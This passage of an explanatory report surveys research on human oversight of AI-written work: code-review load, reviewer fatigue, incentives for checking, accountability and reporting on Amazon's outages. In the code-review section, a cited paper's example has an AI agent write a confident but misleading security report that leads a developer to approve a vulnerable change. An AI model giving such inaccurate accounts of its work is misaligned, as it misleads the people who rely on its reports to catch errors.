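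The number of comments per thousand lines of code fell much further. By June 2026 it was 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with AI use and 46% for the rest. Bodkin and colleagues read this as a sign of declining attention, but it could equally mean that the same amount of attention had to cover more code. The median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code as in early 2024. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on that much more code, the rate per line would have fallen to about 35% of its early-2024 level. This comparison is rough because it mixes a median with a pooled rate, but it resembles what happened at the company, where reviewers kept commenting on about three pull requests a month as the volume grew.

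Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, found a much wider gap in popular open-source repositories. Among merged pull requests that developers had written with AI, 79% had no review or comment from anyone else, compared with about 20% of those written without AI. The researchers suspect that developers mostly gave AI the easy jobs, which would need less discussion, but they did not test this. Of the 4,751 merged pull requests submitted by automated AI accounts, only 83 had no human response. Maintainers may look harder at code that no person has vouched for, though these may also have been different kinds of task.

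Gao and colleagues counted any human response, while Bodkin and colleagues counted formal reviews in a different set of projects, so their results are hard to compare. But in both studies and the company's records, more AI-written code does not produce a fixed drop in human review, because each project can decide whether code may be merged without human review.

### When submissions outgrow the reviewers

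Patent offices, courts and scientific journals also have to review what other people produce with AI. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, offers a general theory of such institutions. It is a theoretical work by a single author and uses no data of its own. Its starting point is the multiplication behind the colleague's workload in the price-report example. Let *V* be the number of items that need review in a given period, *L* the time it takes to review one properly, and *C* the reviewing time available. People can review everything properly only if

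*V × L ≤ C*.

Let *p* be the probability that an item contains an error and *d* the probability that a reviewer detects it. The number of errors that get through is *V × p × (1 − d)*. Better AI reduces *p*, but it can also increase *V*, and *d* falls when reviewers have too much to do.

Naito gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half. If the agency used to wrongly approve 2% of 1,000 applications, it let through 20 harmful ones, and at 1% of 3,000 it lets through 30. The error rate would have to fall to a third of its old level to keep the number of harmful approvals the same. The example assumes the added applications are as likely to be harmful as the old ones.

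Reverts at the software company follow the same pattern. He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised reverts per developer by 40% and pull requests per developer by 80%, so the share of pull requests that were reverts fell by about a fifth.

Whether the number of errors or the error rate matters more depends on how much harm an error can do. A software company may gladly accept 40% more reverts in return for 80% more changes, and an agency with three times as many applications presumably approves many more useful products too. Naito's preference for counting errors makes most sense where a single error can do severe or irreversible harm, as when an agency approves a dangerous medicine.

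The theory also implies that hiring reviewers only postpones overload. If the workload grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity grows by a constant amount, the workload must eventually exceed capacity. With growth of 30% a year and otherwise fixed capacity, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years. Volume at the software company tripled in little more than a year, and if that pace continued, doubling the number of reviewers would delay overload by about eight months. Halving a moderate growth rate, by contrast, roughly doubles the time left. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much each person can submit and capping the hours that reviewers work on submissions. In a simulation, the full proposal delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone, but Naito assumed the parameter ranges rather than estimating them from data.

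The argument fails if growth in submissions levels off, or if capacity can grow at the same percentage rate. AI reviewers might allow capacity to grow that fast. Naito objects that when a person is accountable for the result, somebody has to check the AI reviewer as well. This objection holds only if the organisation insists on human review. The software company relaxed this requirement for part of its code, which reduced the formula's *V*, the number of items that needed a person.

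Naito limits the theory to cases where errors can do severe or irreversible harm, no mechanical test can establish whether an item is correct, a human reviewer or the deployer is accountable, and anyone can submit. The software company clearly meets only the accountability condition. Automated tests can catch some of its errors, and engineers can undo many changes. Managers control who submits code and could limit each developer's open pull requests without asking anyone, whereas a court cannot easily turn litigants away. A hospital that uses AI to help a fixed staff make diagnoses also falls outside the theory, because it controls the caseload and AI does not add to it.

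The formula cannot determine how much detection falls when reviewers are short of time, so this has to be measured. Naito cites evidence from patent examination, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. Once promoted, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

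## Fatigue and missed errors among people who oversee AI

People who check AI output for much of the day may get tired as well as run short of time. In January 2026, researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies, and they published the results in *Harvard Business Review* in March. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the workers who use AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. The researchers call this "AI brain fry". Workers described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions.

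The researchers also compared workers whose AI tools needed a lot of direct monitoring with workers whose tools needed little. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives reading and interpreting a language model's text as an example of high oversight, and having an agent complete administrative tasks as an example of low oversight. The table combines results from that article and from Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI ‘Brain Fry,’ Report Finds*.

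| What workers rated | Groups compared | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | High and low oversight | 14% higher |
| Mental fatigue | High and low oversight | 12% higher |
| Information overload | High and low oversight | 19% higher |
| How often they make minor errors | With and without brain fry | 11% higher |
| How often they make major errors | With and without brain fry | 39% higher |
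| Burnout | Using AI to replace routine tasks, or not | 15% lower |

All of these scores are self-reported by workers. The 39% reflects higher ratings from people with brain fry when asked how often they made major errors, rather than a count of those errors.

Burnout and brain fry are different kinds of strain, so one can change without the other. Burnout surveys mostly measure physical and emotional exhaustion, while brain fry is a short-term overload of attention and working memory. Workers who handed routine tasks to AI were less burnt out but no less mentally fatigued. An employer that surveys staff only about burnout could therefore see an improvement while the people who check AI output are becoming more mentally tired.

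The other strong predictor of fatigue was whether AI had increased a worker's overall workload. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* quotes the researchers as saying that oversight and extra work together increase an employee's "sphere of accountability", because the employee has to watch more outcomes in the same time. Workers felt more productive with a second and a third AI tool, but less productive with a fourth.

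### Does oversight cause the errors?

BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* claims that brain fry can increase employee errors. A second BCG summary says only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion. The cross-sectional survey questioned each worker only once, so it cannot show whether the fatigue or the errors came first. Workers who make many mistakes may be tired from correcting them. A demanding job with tight deadlines could produce heavy oversight, fatigue and errors together. A worker having a bad week might also give gloomier answers to every question.

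The brain fry question also names AI as the cause of the fatigue, so anyone who says yes has already accepted that explanation. The error figures compare people with and without brain fry, rather than people who do a lot of oversight and people who do little, so even the correlation between oversight and errors is indirect.

Workers can also report only errors they know about. If a reviewer approved a wrong price and no client has complained, the survey misses that error, even though it is the kind oversight should prevent. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* adds that BCG advises companies on AI projects, so it has a commercial interest in how employers respond.

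The survey is reasonable evidence that many people who oversee AI find it tiring. To show that the workload makes them miss errors, researchers would need to randomly assign people different amounts of oversight, plant errors, and count how many they catch.

### Dividing attention between systems

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on automation in 2010 and found that *complacency*, or insufficient monitoring of a system that usually works, occurs mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites the same review for two kinds of error that result from relying too much on an imperfect aid: *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and *commission errors*, in which a person follows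 wrong advice.

This would explain why an overloaded reviewer can do worse even on work they know well. The colleague from the price-report example may notice that a rival's price looks old if he has only that report to check, but if he also has messages to answer and two other agents to watch, the tidy table is the easiest thing to neglect.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarises research in which oversight worsened when one operator had to monitor several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure. It also cites evidence that more automation often lowers workload and improves routine performance, but leaves people less aware of what is going on and slower to recover when the automation fails.

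Much of this evidence comes from studies of cockpits, control rooms and robots. Recent experiments with AI agents are small, and they provide more evidence on how people miss errors than on how many agents one person can supervise. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete Python programming tasks with a single coding agent. The agent wrote correct code, code with a defect that made the checks fail, or code with a defect that passed the checks. Participants readily spotted the defects that made the checks fail, but often missed the others while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some had the evidence and misread it.

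Automated tests can already catch many visible failures, so a software company mainly needs human reviewers to find errors that cause no visible failure. Participants were bad at finding these errors, even with only one agent to watch. They were still confident in their checking, which is a reason to doubt surveys that ask people how well they check.

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted output without evaluating it. Several said they checked less when they were rushed or when little was at stake. Past success also led to less checking. As one user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said that when really busy, they might not realise they had stopped paying attention. One user started verifying again only after the AI cited an article that did not exist. Twelve interviews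 are too few to show how common each reason is.

*ParallelPilot* (2026) tested whether a new interface helps developers coordinate and monitor several AI coding sessions at once, in an 80-minute study with 16 developers. The study was not designed to measure how workload affects error detection, which would require varying the number of sessions and counting the missed errors.

Better interfaces may make oversight faster. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a test of a new interface for checking the work of a multi-agent system. Users found errors faster and became more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. The time saved helps people who have too much to check, but the added confidence is worrying because it may make them less likely to look again.

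Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents gradually weakens the abilities that oversight needs. Because agents repeatedly ask for permission to continue, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do exactly what its plan says or that code must be correct if it passes its tests. Over longer periods, their skills fade through lack of practice, as Bainbridge warned of plant operators. This is a position paper, and part of its evidence is users' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers rotate people out of oversight roles, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills.

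People may also check AI output less carefully when it looks polished. The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry*, a newsletter article by a senior adviser to BCG, cites an analysis by Anthropic of how people use its AI systems. When the output looked more polished, users were 3 percentage points less likely to question the reasoning and more than 5 points less likely to notice missing context. These differences are small, but AI can make even a bad draft look finished.

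In the same article, Jason Lemkin, who runs a company that has moved much of its sales work to AI agents, estimates that one agent takes three to four hours a week to manage, about the same as an employee. At that rate, ten agents would take 30 to 40 hours, roughly one person's working week. Such estimates are rare, and this one is a single executive's impression. An agent that only sorts email presumably takes far less time.

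### Why people may check less as AI improves

Even a rested reviewer with enough time may have little reason to check carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School model this problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. In their model, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises as the AI becomes more reliable (Knowledge at Wharton, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes a more general version of the problem.

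In the model, an AI system gets an item wrong with probability *p*. A reviewer chooses how much effort to put into checking it. The employer cannot observe this effort and pays according to whether the final item is correct. If the reviewer approves everything unread, the item is correct with probability 1 − *p*. A reviewer who makes an effort finds an existing error with probability *q*, which raises this probability to 1 − *p*(1 − *q*).

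Let *R* be the bonus for a correct item and *c* the cost of the effort to the reviewer. Checking raises the expected bonus by *p × q × R*, so it pays only if

*R ≥ c / (p × q)*.

Suppose the colleague values the effort of a careful check at $5, and the check always finds the error if there is one, so *q* is 1. The firm pays him a $50 bonus for each report that turns out to be correct. If the AI makes an error in one report in 10, he gets the bonus 90% of the time by approving everything and every time by checking. Checking therefore earns him an extra $5 per report on average, just enough to cover his effort. If the AI makes an error in one report in 1,000, checking earns him only 5 cents more per report, because he would get the bonus 99.9% of the time without reading anything.

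| Reports with an AI error | Expected gain from checking, with a $50 bonus | Bonus needed to cover $5 of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $5.00 | $50 |
| 1 in 100 | $0.50 | $500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.05 | $5,000 |

With the most reliable AI, the firm would have to pay the worker $5,000 per correct report to buy $5 worth of checking, and he would collect nearly all of it even if he never checked. Paying him $5,000 only when he catches an error would be much cheaper, averaging $5 a report if he catches one error in 1,000 reports. But the firm would then have to verify which of his corrections were genuine, and he might check for months before he earned anything.

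Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate payment rules, including random spot checks and bonuses for overall accuracy, cannot solve the problem if they depend only on whether the final items are correct. The minimum cost they derive for such rules grows more slowly than the simple bonus as errors become rarer. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, it triples when the error rate falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, while the simple bonus grows a hundredfold. But the minimum still grows without limit, and the actual cost can be higher.

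Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. If the firm puts a known mistake into one report in 20 and pays the reviewer $100 for each one he catches, checking earns him an average of $5 a report, however good the AI is. He must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, so they suggest reusing mistakes the AI made in the past. Checking planted errors also takes time without producing new reports, which is a disadvantage where reviewers are already short of time.

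Cachon's simpler suggestion, reported in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, is to make inspection faster or easier. If the colleague's check cost him 50 cents of effort instead of $5, every bonus in the last column would fall by 90%. It also helps if the AI is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because reviewers can then concentrate on the tasks it does poorly. A firm that cannot do either might rationally rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

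Experiments support the idea that people try less hard when they expect the AI to be right. In one by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, discussed in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters judged résumés with AI help of varying quality. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed its recommendations more blindly and made worse judgements than those with the weaker AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also found that people reduced their effort when the AI's prediction was confident, and concluded that the best policy was to automate those cases and send the uncertain ones to people.

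Their conclusion implies that checking less can be the right decision. If the AI rarely makes a mistake on a certain kind of report, the colleague's time may be better spent elsewhere. Qi and Wang study this with a theoretical model of a worker who divides limited effort among projects. A better AI always improves their combined results if the worker judges its ability accurately, because the worker shifts effort to additional projects. But a worker who overrates the AI withdraws too much effort, and over a certain range a better AI makes the combined results worse. An employer therefore has to know how often its AI is wrong, and on what kinds of task, to judge whether a worker who checks less is delegating sensibly or being negligent.

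The contracting model leaves out professional pride and the wish not to let colleagues down. It also leaves out punishment, since the employer can pay reviewers but not fine them. If one report in 1,000 contains an error, the threat of punishment alone would make a $5 check worthwhile only if the reviewer expected each missed error to cost him the equivalent of $5,000. A reprimand or the loss of his job might well be as bad for him as that. Threatening him would be far cheaper for the firm than paying the bonus, but he would bear the risk.

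### When reviewers fear the blame

Fear of being held accountable can motivate people to check the AI's work, but it also adds to the strain. Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began to adopt AI. The company promoted the technology heavily, appointing "AI ambassadors" and giving staff a "maturity model" for assessing their own use of AI.

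Alami and colleagues identified five psychological costs, two of which were *accountability anxiety* and a heavier workload with more intense mental effort. These two are connected because developers remain responsible for code that AI wrote and have to work out how it functions before they can vouch for it. Some developers responded with deliberate oversight routines, while others resigned themselves to the strain. Pressure to adopt AI and unclear rules about its use made the costs worse.

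Few of these developers opposed AI, so their anxiety was not simply resistance to new technology. But the study covers a single company that was pushing adoption hard, and the interviews cannot show whether anxious developers caught more errors. High stakes alone evidently do not predict fatigue. Errors in legal and compliance work can have serious consequences, yet only about 5% of legal and compliance staff in the BCG survey reported brain fry, the lowest share of any group.

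The effect of accountability on judgement depends on its form. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed psychological experiments in which people expected to have to justify their judgements. They concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn of it before they form an opinion and do not know what their audience wants to hear. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about accuracy and how people reached their judgement than about a particular outcome. People who know what the audience wants tend to move towards that view, and those who learn they are accountable only after committing themselves tend to defend their decision.

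The colleague with the price report meets only some of these conditions. He knows in advance that he may have to explain his approval, but he also knows that his manager wants the report out by Friday, so approving it is the answer most likely to please. He sees the AI's figures before forming his own view, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision when they see it first. If his firm only asks how he checked a report after a client complains, it is judging him by the outcome.

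The firm could come closer to Lerner and Tetlock's conditions by picking some approved reports at random, including correct ones, and asking reviewers to explain what they checked and why. The questioner would need to know the market, and both the questioner and the reviewers would need extra time. Alami and colleagues recommend that employers recognise verification as legitimate work.

Holding reviewers accountable without giving them that time can leave even more work unchecked. In his 6 hours, the colleague could check 18 of the week's 30 reports at 20 minutes each. If fear of blame leads him to spend 30 minutes on each, he may catch more errors in the reports he reads, but he will get through only 12.

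## Authors, reviewers and senior engineers: who answers for AI-written code

A reviewer's load also depends on how carefully the author checked the work before handing it over. An author who has an AI agent write a code change may be unable to explain what it is for or why it was built that way, which someone who wrote it by hand usually could. The reviewer then has to work this out.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues describe how this happens at a large multinational software company whose developers have widespread access to AI. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen because they reviewed a lot of code. They then surveyed randomly selected developers between 29 July and 21 August 2026, and 2,590 took part.

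### When the author cannot explain the code

When one interviewee asks authors why they did not do something differently, they reply that the AI wrote it that way and they left it. Another interviewee tried to coach an author's AI agent through review comments, but the agent never did the job properly. This reviewer said more responsibility now fell on reviewers, with "zero responsibility on the authors".

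Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up the search page of an online shop. The agent makes the page keep a copy of recent results, and the tests pass. The reviewer asks whether customers might see old prices. The developer pastes her question into the agent, which replies that the copy is safe and adds 200 lines of code to make sure, which the reviewer also has to read. By the time she approves the change, she is the only person who has thought about old prices. The developer is listed as the author, but if a customer later pays the wrong price, colleagues will probably ask the reviewer, because she can explain how the page works.

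The table shows the shares of developers who had each experience more often or less often than before AI-assisted coding. The rest reported no change.

| Experience in code review | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
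| The reviewer spent extra time on a poorly explained change | 42% | 25% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The author left problems they should have caught | 35% | 28% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The author's revisions did not address the comments | 24% | 31% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

On a separate question, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with the volume of reviews, and 22% said it had become easier.

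These percentages count people rather than incidents, so a reviewer who went from seeing one unexplained change a year to seeing two counts the same as one who went from one to fifty. When Newman and colleagues asked how often each problem occurs today, 24% said that at least half the time, authors were unable to explain a change. Most reviewers therefore still deal mainly with authors who can explain their code. 35% said that at least half the time, their own reviews were less thorough than they wanted.

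Some things did not get worse. The small rise in problems that authors should have caught could be chance, and authors became somewhat less likely to ignore comments. Descriptions of changes improved greatly, probably because AI writes them quickly. But interviewees said that AI-generated descriptions often leave out why the author made the change. A reviewer may read a long, tidy description and then find that the author can't add anything to it.

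The survey has several weaknesses. Only 9% of the people who received the email gave usable answers, and 6% finished the questionnaire. Developers annoyed by AI-written code may have been more likely to answer, or the most overloaded reviewers may not have had time. The comparisons in the table come from 242 to 317 of the 2,590 people per question and rely on their memories of reviewing before AI. The researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, although many of their results are unfavourable to such tools.

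### When AI does the reviewing

Before AI, code review was one way software teams shared accountability. In interviews reported in *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024), all but one of the engineers said their teams practised code review. They described review as a strong check on their work, partly because they wanted to meet their colleagues' expectations.

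*Engagement in Code Review* (Alami et al., 2025) compared code review by colleagues with review by a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. When colleagues reviewed their code, engineers saw quality as the whole team's responsibility. When a language model reviewed it, they still felt accountable, but to their own professional standards rather than to their peers.

AI can therefore shift accountability toward the reviewer or the author, depending on which job it takes over. A colleague who reviews AI-written code takes on part of what the author used to answer for, while a person whose code is reviewed only by AI answers for it alone, because no colleague has approved it. Both can happen in one company. At the software company that doubled its output, people reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests, but each reviewer approved more pull requests than before.

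AI review also produces comments that somebody has to check. In a survey reported in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), developers wrote of the need to "review the AI review". One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed avoided running an AI reviewer on other people's pull requests, feeling that whoever runs it takes on the job of verifying all its comments.

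Others found that AI gave both reviewers and authors an excuse. A reviewer can say the criticism came from the AI, and the author can reply that they don't know why the AI wrote the code that way.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives an example with more serious consequences. An AI agent writes a confident but misleading security report about a change, a developer relies on it and approves the change, and attackers later break in. The paper calls the difficulty of deciding who is liable a problem of many hands, a term Thompson used for government decisions. It proposes that only human reviewers should have the authority to merge code. That settles who decides, but the developer in the example already had this authority and lacked a reliable way to tell that the report was wrong.

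In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of developers who used AI for reviewing said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse, while 68% found reviewing faster and 11% slower. Yet they had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume than developers who didn't use it, and on one measure they had slightly more. The most likely explanation is that overloaded reviewers are the ones who turn to AI. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could otherwise take up eight hours a day.

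### More people, or a few experienced ones?

Much of this is consistent with accountability broadening. Reviewers have to explain code that its authors do not understand, and engineers take over half-finished changes from designers. Some teams at the company also maintain instructions for other people's AI reviewers, which arguably makes those teams partly answerable for what the AI reviewers miss.

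The work of catching errors, however, may increasingly fall to a few experienced people. The 24 interviewees had a median of 14 years' experience, and most had heavy review loads. They complained that authors repeated mistakes and ignored their comments more than before, whereas the randomly chosen survey respondents said both had become less common. Newman and colleagues suggest that people who review a lot may meet careless authors more often. Old code may also explain the difference, because many interviewees worked in a repository with a lot of it, and AI makes more mistakes there. The published results do not separate senior from junior respondents, so the survey cannot show whether more of this work is falling to senior engineers.

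There are also practical reasons to expect concentration. Reviewers used to save time by trusting colleagues with a good record. One interviewee said that every pull request now needs the same scrutiny as if an intern had written it, because a reviewer cannot tell how much of it the colleague wrote or read. The errors that remain also tend to require specialist knowledge to spot. In one case, AI fixed a fault in an email product but introduced another that affected how nearly everyone viewed their mail, and the team noticed only after merging the change. To catch it, a reviewer would have needed to know how the two parts of the product were connected.

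Some reviewers cope by specialising. Three in ten had started reviewing changes to a narrower part of the product, or had narrowed their focus further. This saves them time, but it may leave fewer people able to check each part.

Difficult checking could become more concentrated over time. Among respondents, 62% agreed and 19% disagreed that reviewing had become less of an opportunity to mentor authors, while 50% agreed and 28% disagreed that it had become less useful for learning new approaches to coding. One interviewee felt like a go-between who passed comments back to a language model. If junior engineers learn less from reviews, fewer of them will be able to take over the difficult checking later. This is speculation, because only 8% of respondents had never reviewed code without AI around, and Newman and colleagues could say little about how such people learn.

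The two claims can both be true because the people who approve code may not be the ones who could find its errors. More people are approving code, but the knowledge needed to find subtle errors probably isn't spreading. A junior colleague who approves the faster search page becomes partly answerable for it, even if only one senior engineer knows that the shop changes its prices every hour.

Neither claim establishes who bears the consequences. These studies rely on developers' own accounts of their work and sense of responsibility, and do not track whom managers blamed or disciplined after a failure. A company can also assign responsibility by rule, for instance by requiring a senior engineer to approve other people's AI-assisted changes.

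### The rule that Amazon says it never made

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had introduced a rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes, after several outages on its shopping website. Fortune relayed the report (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, had told staff that a weekly meeting on 10 March would look into the outages, and an internal briefing listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Amazon told Fortune that it had no such sign-off requirement and that the meeting was a regular one.

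Other outlets stated the rule as fact, including The Decoder (*Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*), Techzine and PC Gamer (*Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code*). They all relied on the Financial Times, so they do not independently confirm it.

Two other news organisations obtained internal documents, and published summaries describe a different rule. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. According to NDTV's summary of a Business Insider report, for 90 days engineers working on about 335 critical systems had to document each change, get two people to review it, and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules.

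Amazon's denial is compatible with this second rule. Amazon publicly rejects reports that it "introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools", but a temporary requirement for critical systems could apply to every change, whether or not anyone used AI. So the evidence for extra review of critical systems is fairly good, but the only evidence for the senior sign-off rule is one newspaper's reporting, and Amazon denies that rule.

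Amazon also disputes that AI caused the outages. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still describes the cause as unrelated to AI, and blames a user error and systems that let the error do more damage than it should have. It adds that the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims. According to Roytburg, the newspaper saw two versions of the briefing document, and somebody had removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

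By Amazon's own account, the wiki was out of date, the AI tool produced a wrong conclusion from it, the engineer acted on that conclusion, and the company's systems failed to contain the damage. Calling this user error puts most of the blame on the person nearest the failure, as in Elish's moral crumple zone, although Amazon accepts that its systems were partly at fault.

Amazon had recently given a similar explanation for a December 2025 disruption at Amazon Web Services, its cloud computing business. A senior employee said engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervening, according to a Financial Times report quoted by The Stack. Amazon said a user had caused the disruption by misconfiguring access controls, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool, GeekWire reported. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, an opinion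 piece, accuses the company of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect its AI tool.

Senior approval of AI-assisted changes might have done little to prevent the largest of Amazon's March outages. According to internal documents summarized by NDTV, a disruption on 2 March, to which Amazon's AI assistant Q contributed, lost 120,000 orders. Another on 5 March lost 6.3 million after someone released a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process. Enforcing that existing process for everyone would address the problem more directly than a rule about AI.

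### How much time senior approval would take

Other companies may consider the rule that the Financial Times described, whatever Amazon decided, and the review work it would require is easy to estimate. At the software company that doubled its output, developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, and about 90% carried the AI label. If junior and mid-level engineers work at that pace, each produces about 40 AI-assisted changes a month, or two per working day. The table shows the resulting workload for a senior engineer who approves all of them.

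| Engineers per senior | Approvals per day | Daily time at 20 minutes each | Daily time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 8 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 8 | 16 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |

With four engineers, the senior engineer would spend over 13 hours a week on approvals at 20 minutes each. The median respondent in the survey by Newman and colleagues spent 6 to 10 hours a week on all reviewing. She would have to cut each approval to 15 minutes to fit them all into 10 hours, or to 9 minutes to fit them into 6. She would also have her own code to write and her own agents to supervise.

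Amazon's numbers could be very different. Its engineers may open fewer pull requests, and senior engineers may already review many of these changes. Either would mean the rule adds less work. If the rule required senior engineers' approval on top of an ordinary review by a colleague, most of the time they spent on these reviews would be extra.

The rule would also change what people are accountable for. The senior engineer with four colleagues would approve about 160 changes a month and might have to explain any of them a year later. She would have the authority to refuse a change, which many reviewers lack in practice. But a junior engineer who knows she reads everything would have less reason to check the code first and could point to her approval if it fails.

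Requiring two reviewers for every change spreads the work more evenly but greatly increases the total. If each of the five team members opens 44.3 pull requests a month, the team produces about 220 changes and needs about 440 reviews, nearly three times as many as under the senior rule. If they share these equally, each person does about 89 a month, and the senior's load falls by almost half. Amazon reportedly limited its two-reviewer rule to critical systems, which would keep the total down. Two reviewers may catch more problems than one would, but each may also assume that the other looked carefully.

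Critics pointed out that Amazon was asking for more review while cutting staff. It laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. PC Gamer, citing the Financial Times, quotes an employee who said "Our workload is increasing" and added that problems were piling up. One employee's account cannot show how common this was. Roytburg reports that the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, so the layoff totals do not show how many experienced reviewers Amazon lost.

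### Giving the checking back to authors

A company can also reduce its reviewers' load by requiring authors to do more before they ask for a review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about pull requests written largely by AI. Few respondents considered AI authorship alone a reason to reject a change. They were willing to review changes that were limited in scope, explained why the project needed them, and came with evidence beyond automated tests. They also wanted an author who answered questions and someone who would maintain the code after it was merged.

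Rahman and colleagues call a change *reviewable* if a reviewer can spend time on it productively, whether or not it is correct. A correct change with no explanation can take hours to approve, while an unfinished one may be quick to assess if its author says what is missing. They call missing explanation, testing and ownership *reviewability debt* because the reviewer has to make up for what the author left out. The faster search page had this debt, which its author could have reduced by finding out how often the shop changes its prices and including that in the description.

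Many open-source projects have written similar conditions into their rules. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, ranked by stars, which found AI policies in 118 of them. Of these policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use.

Strict conditions can also shut out newcomers. Another study they cite estimates that AI-generated contributions reduced the merge rate for one-time contributors' work by 18%. Reviewers in the survey said they judged newcomers more by how they took part in the current review than by their reputation, so a careful newcomer can earn trust.

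A company needs rules for the employees who submit code, because their colleagues, unlike volunteer maintainers, usually can't ignore a pull request. Newman and colleagues asked developers which practices they had used or seen, and which two had helped most.

| Practice | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
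| Authors explain the purpose of the change and their decisions | 36% | 26% |
| Management encourages or rewards reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Authors finish the change before asking for review | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| The company assigns more people or hours to reviewing | 31% | 11% |
| Authors say how they made the change and how well they understand it | 18% | 10% |
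| Colleagues hold meetings or send messages about review norms | 22% | 3% |

People could choose only practices they knew, so the less common ones could not score highly. Dividing the second column by the first roughly corrects for this. About two thirds of those who knew self-review put it in their top two, while only about a third of those who had seen the company add people or hours ranked that as highly. These are opinions about what helped, and nobody has yet measured whether reviewers at the company had less to do or missed fewer errors because of these practices.

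Self-review works best if the author does it before a colleague reviews the change. One engineering manager, whose team built an AI reviewer, asks everyone to run it before opening a pull request and then uses AI to check that they did. The author can then fix the obvious faults first. Newman and colleagues recommend making this step compulsory and assigning a human reviewer only once the author has dealt with the AI's comments. Several interviewees wanted human review to start only then, so that they could concentrate on the design of a change and whether the product needed it.

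The same manager asks authors to write a short plan explaining the design and the reasons for it, and to keep it with the code. A reviewer can then check what the code does against what the author intended, instead of guessing. A size limit makes the author split a large change into parts that someone can read.

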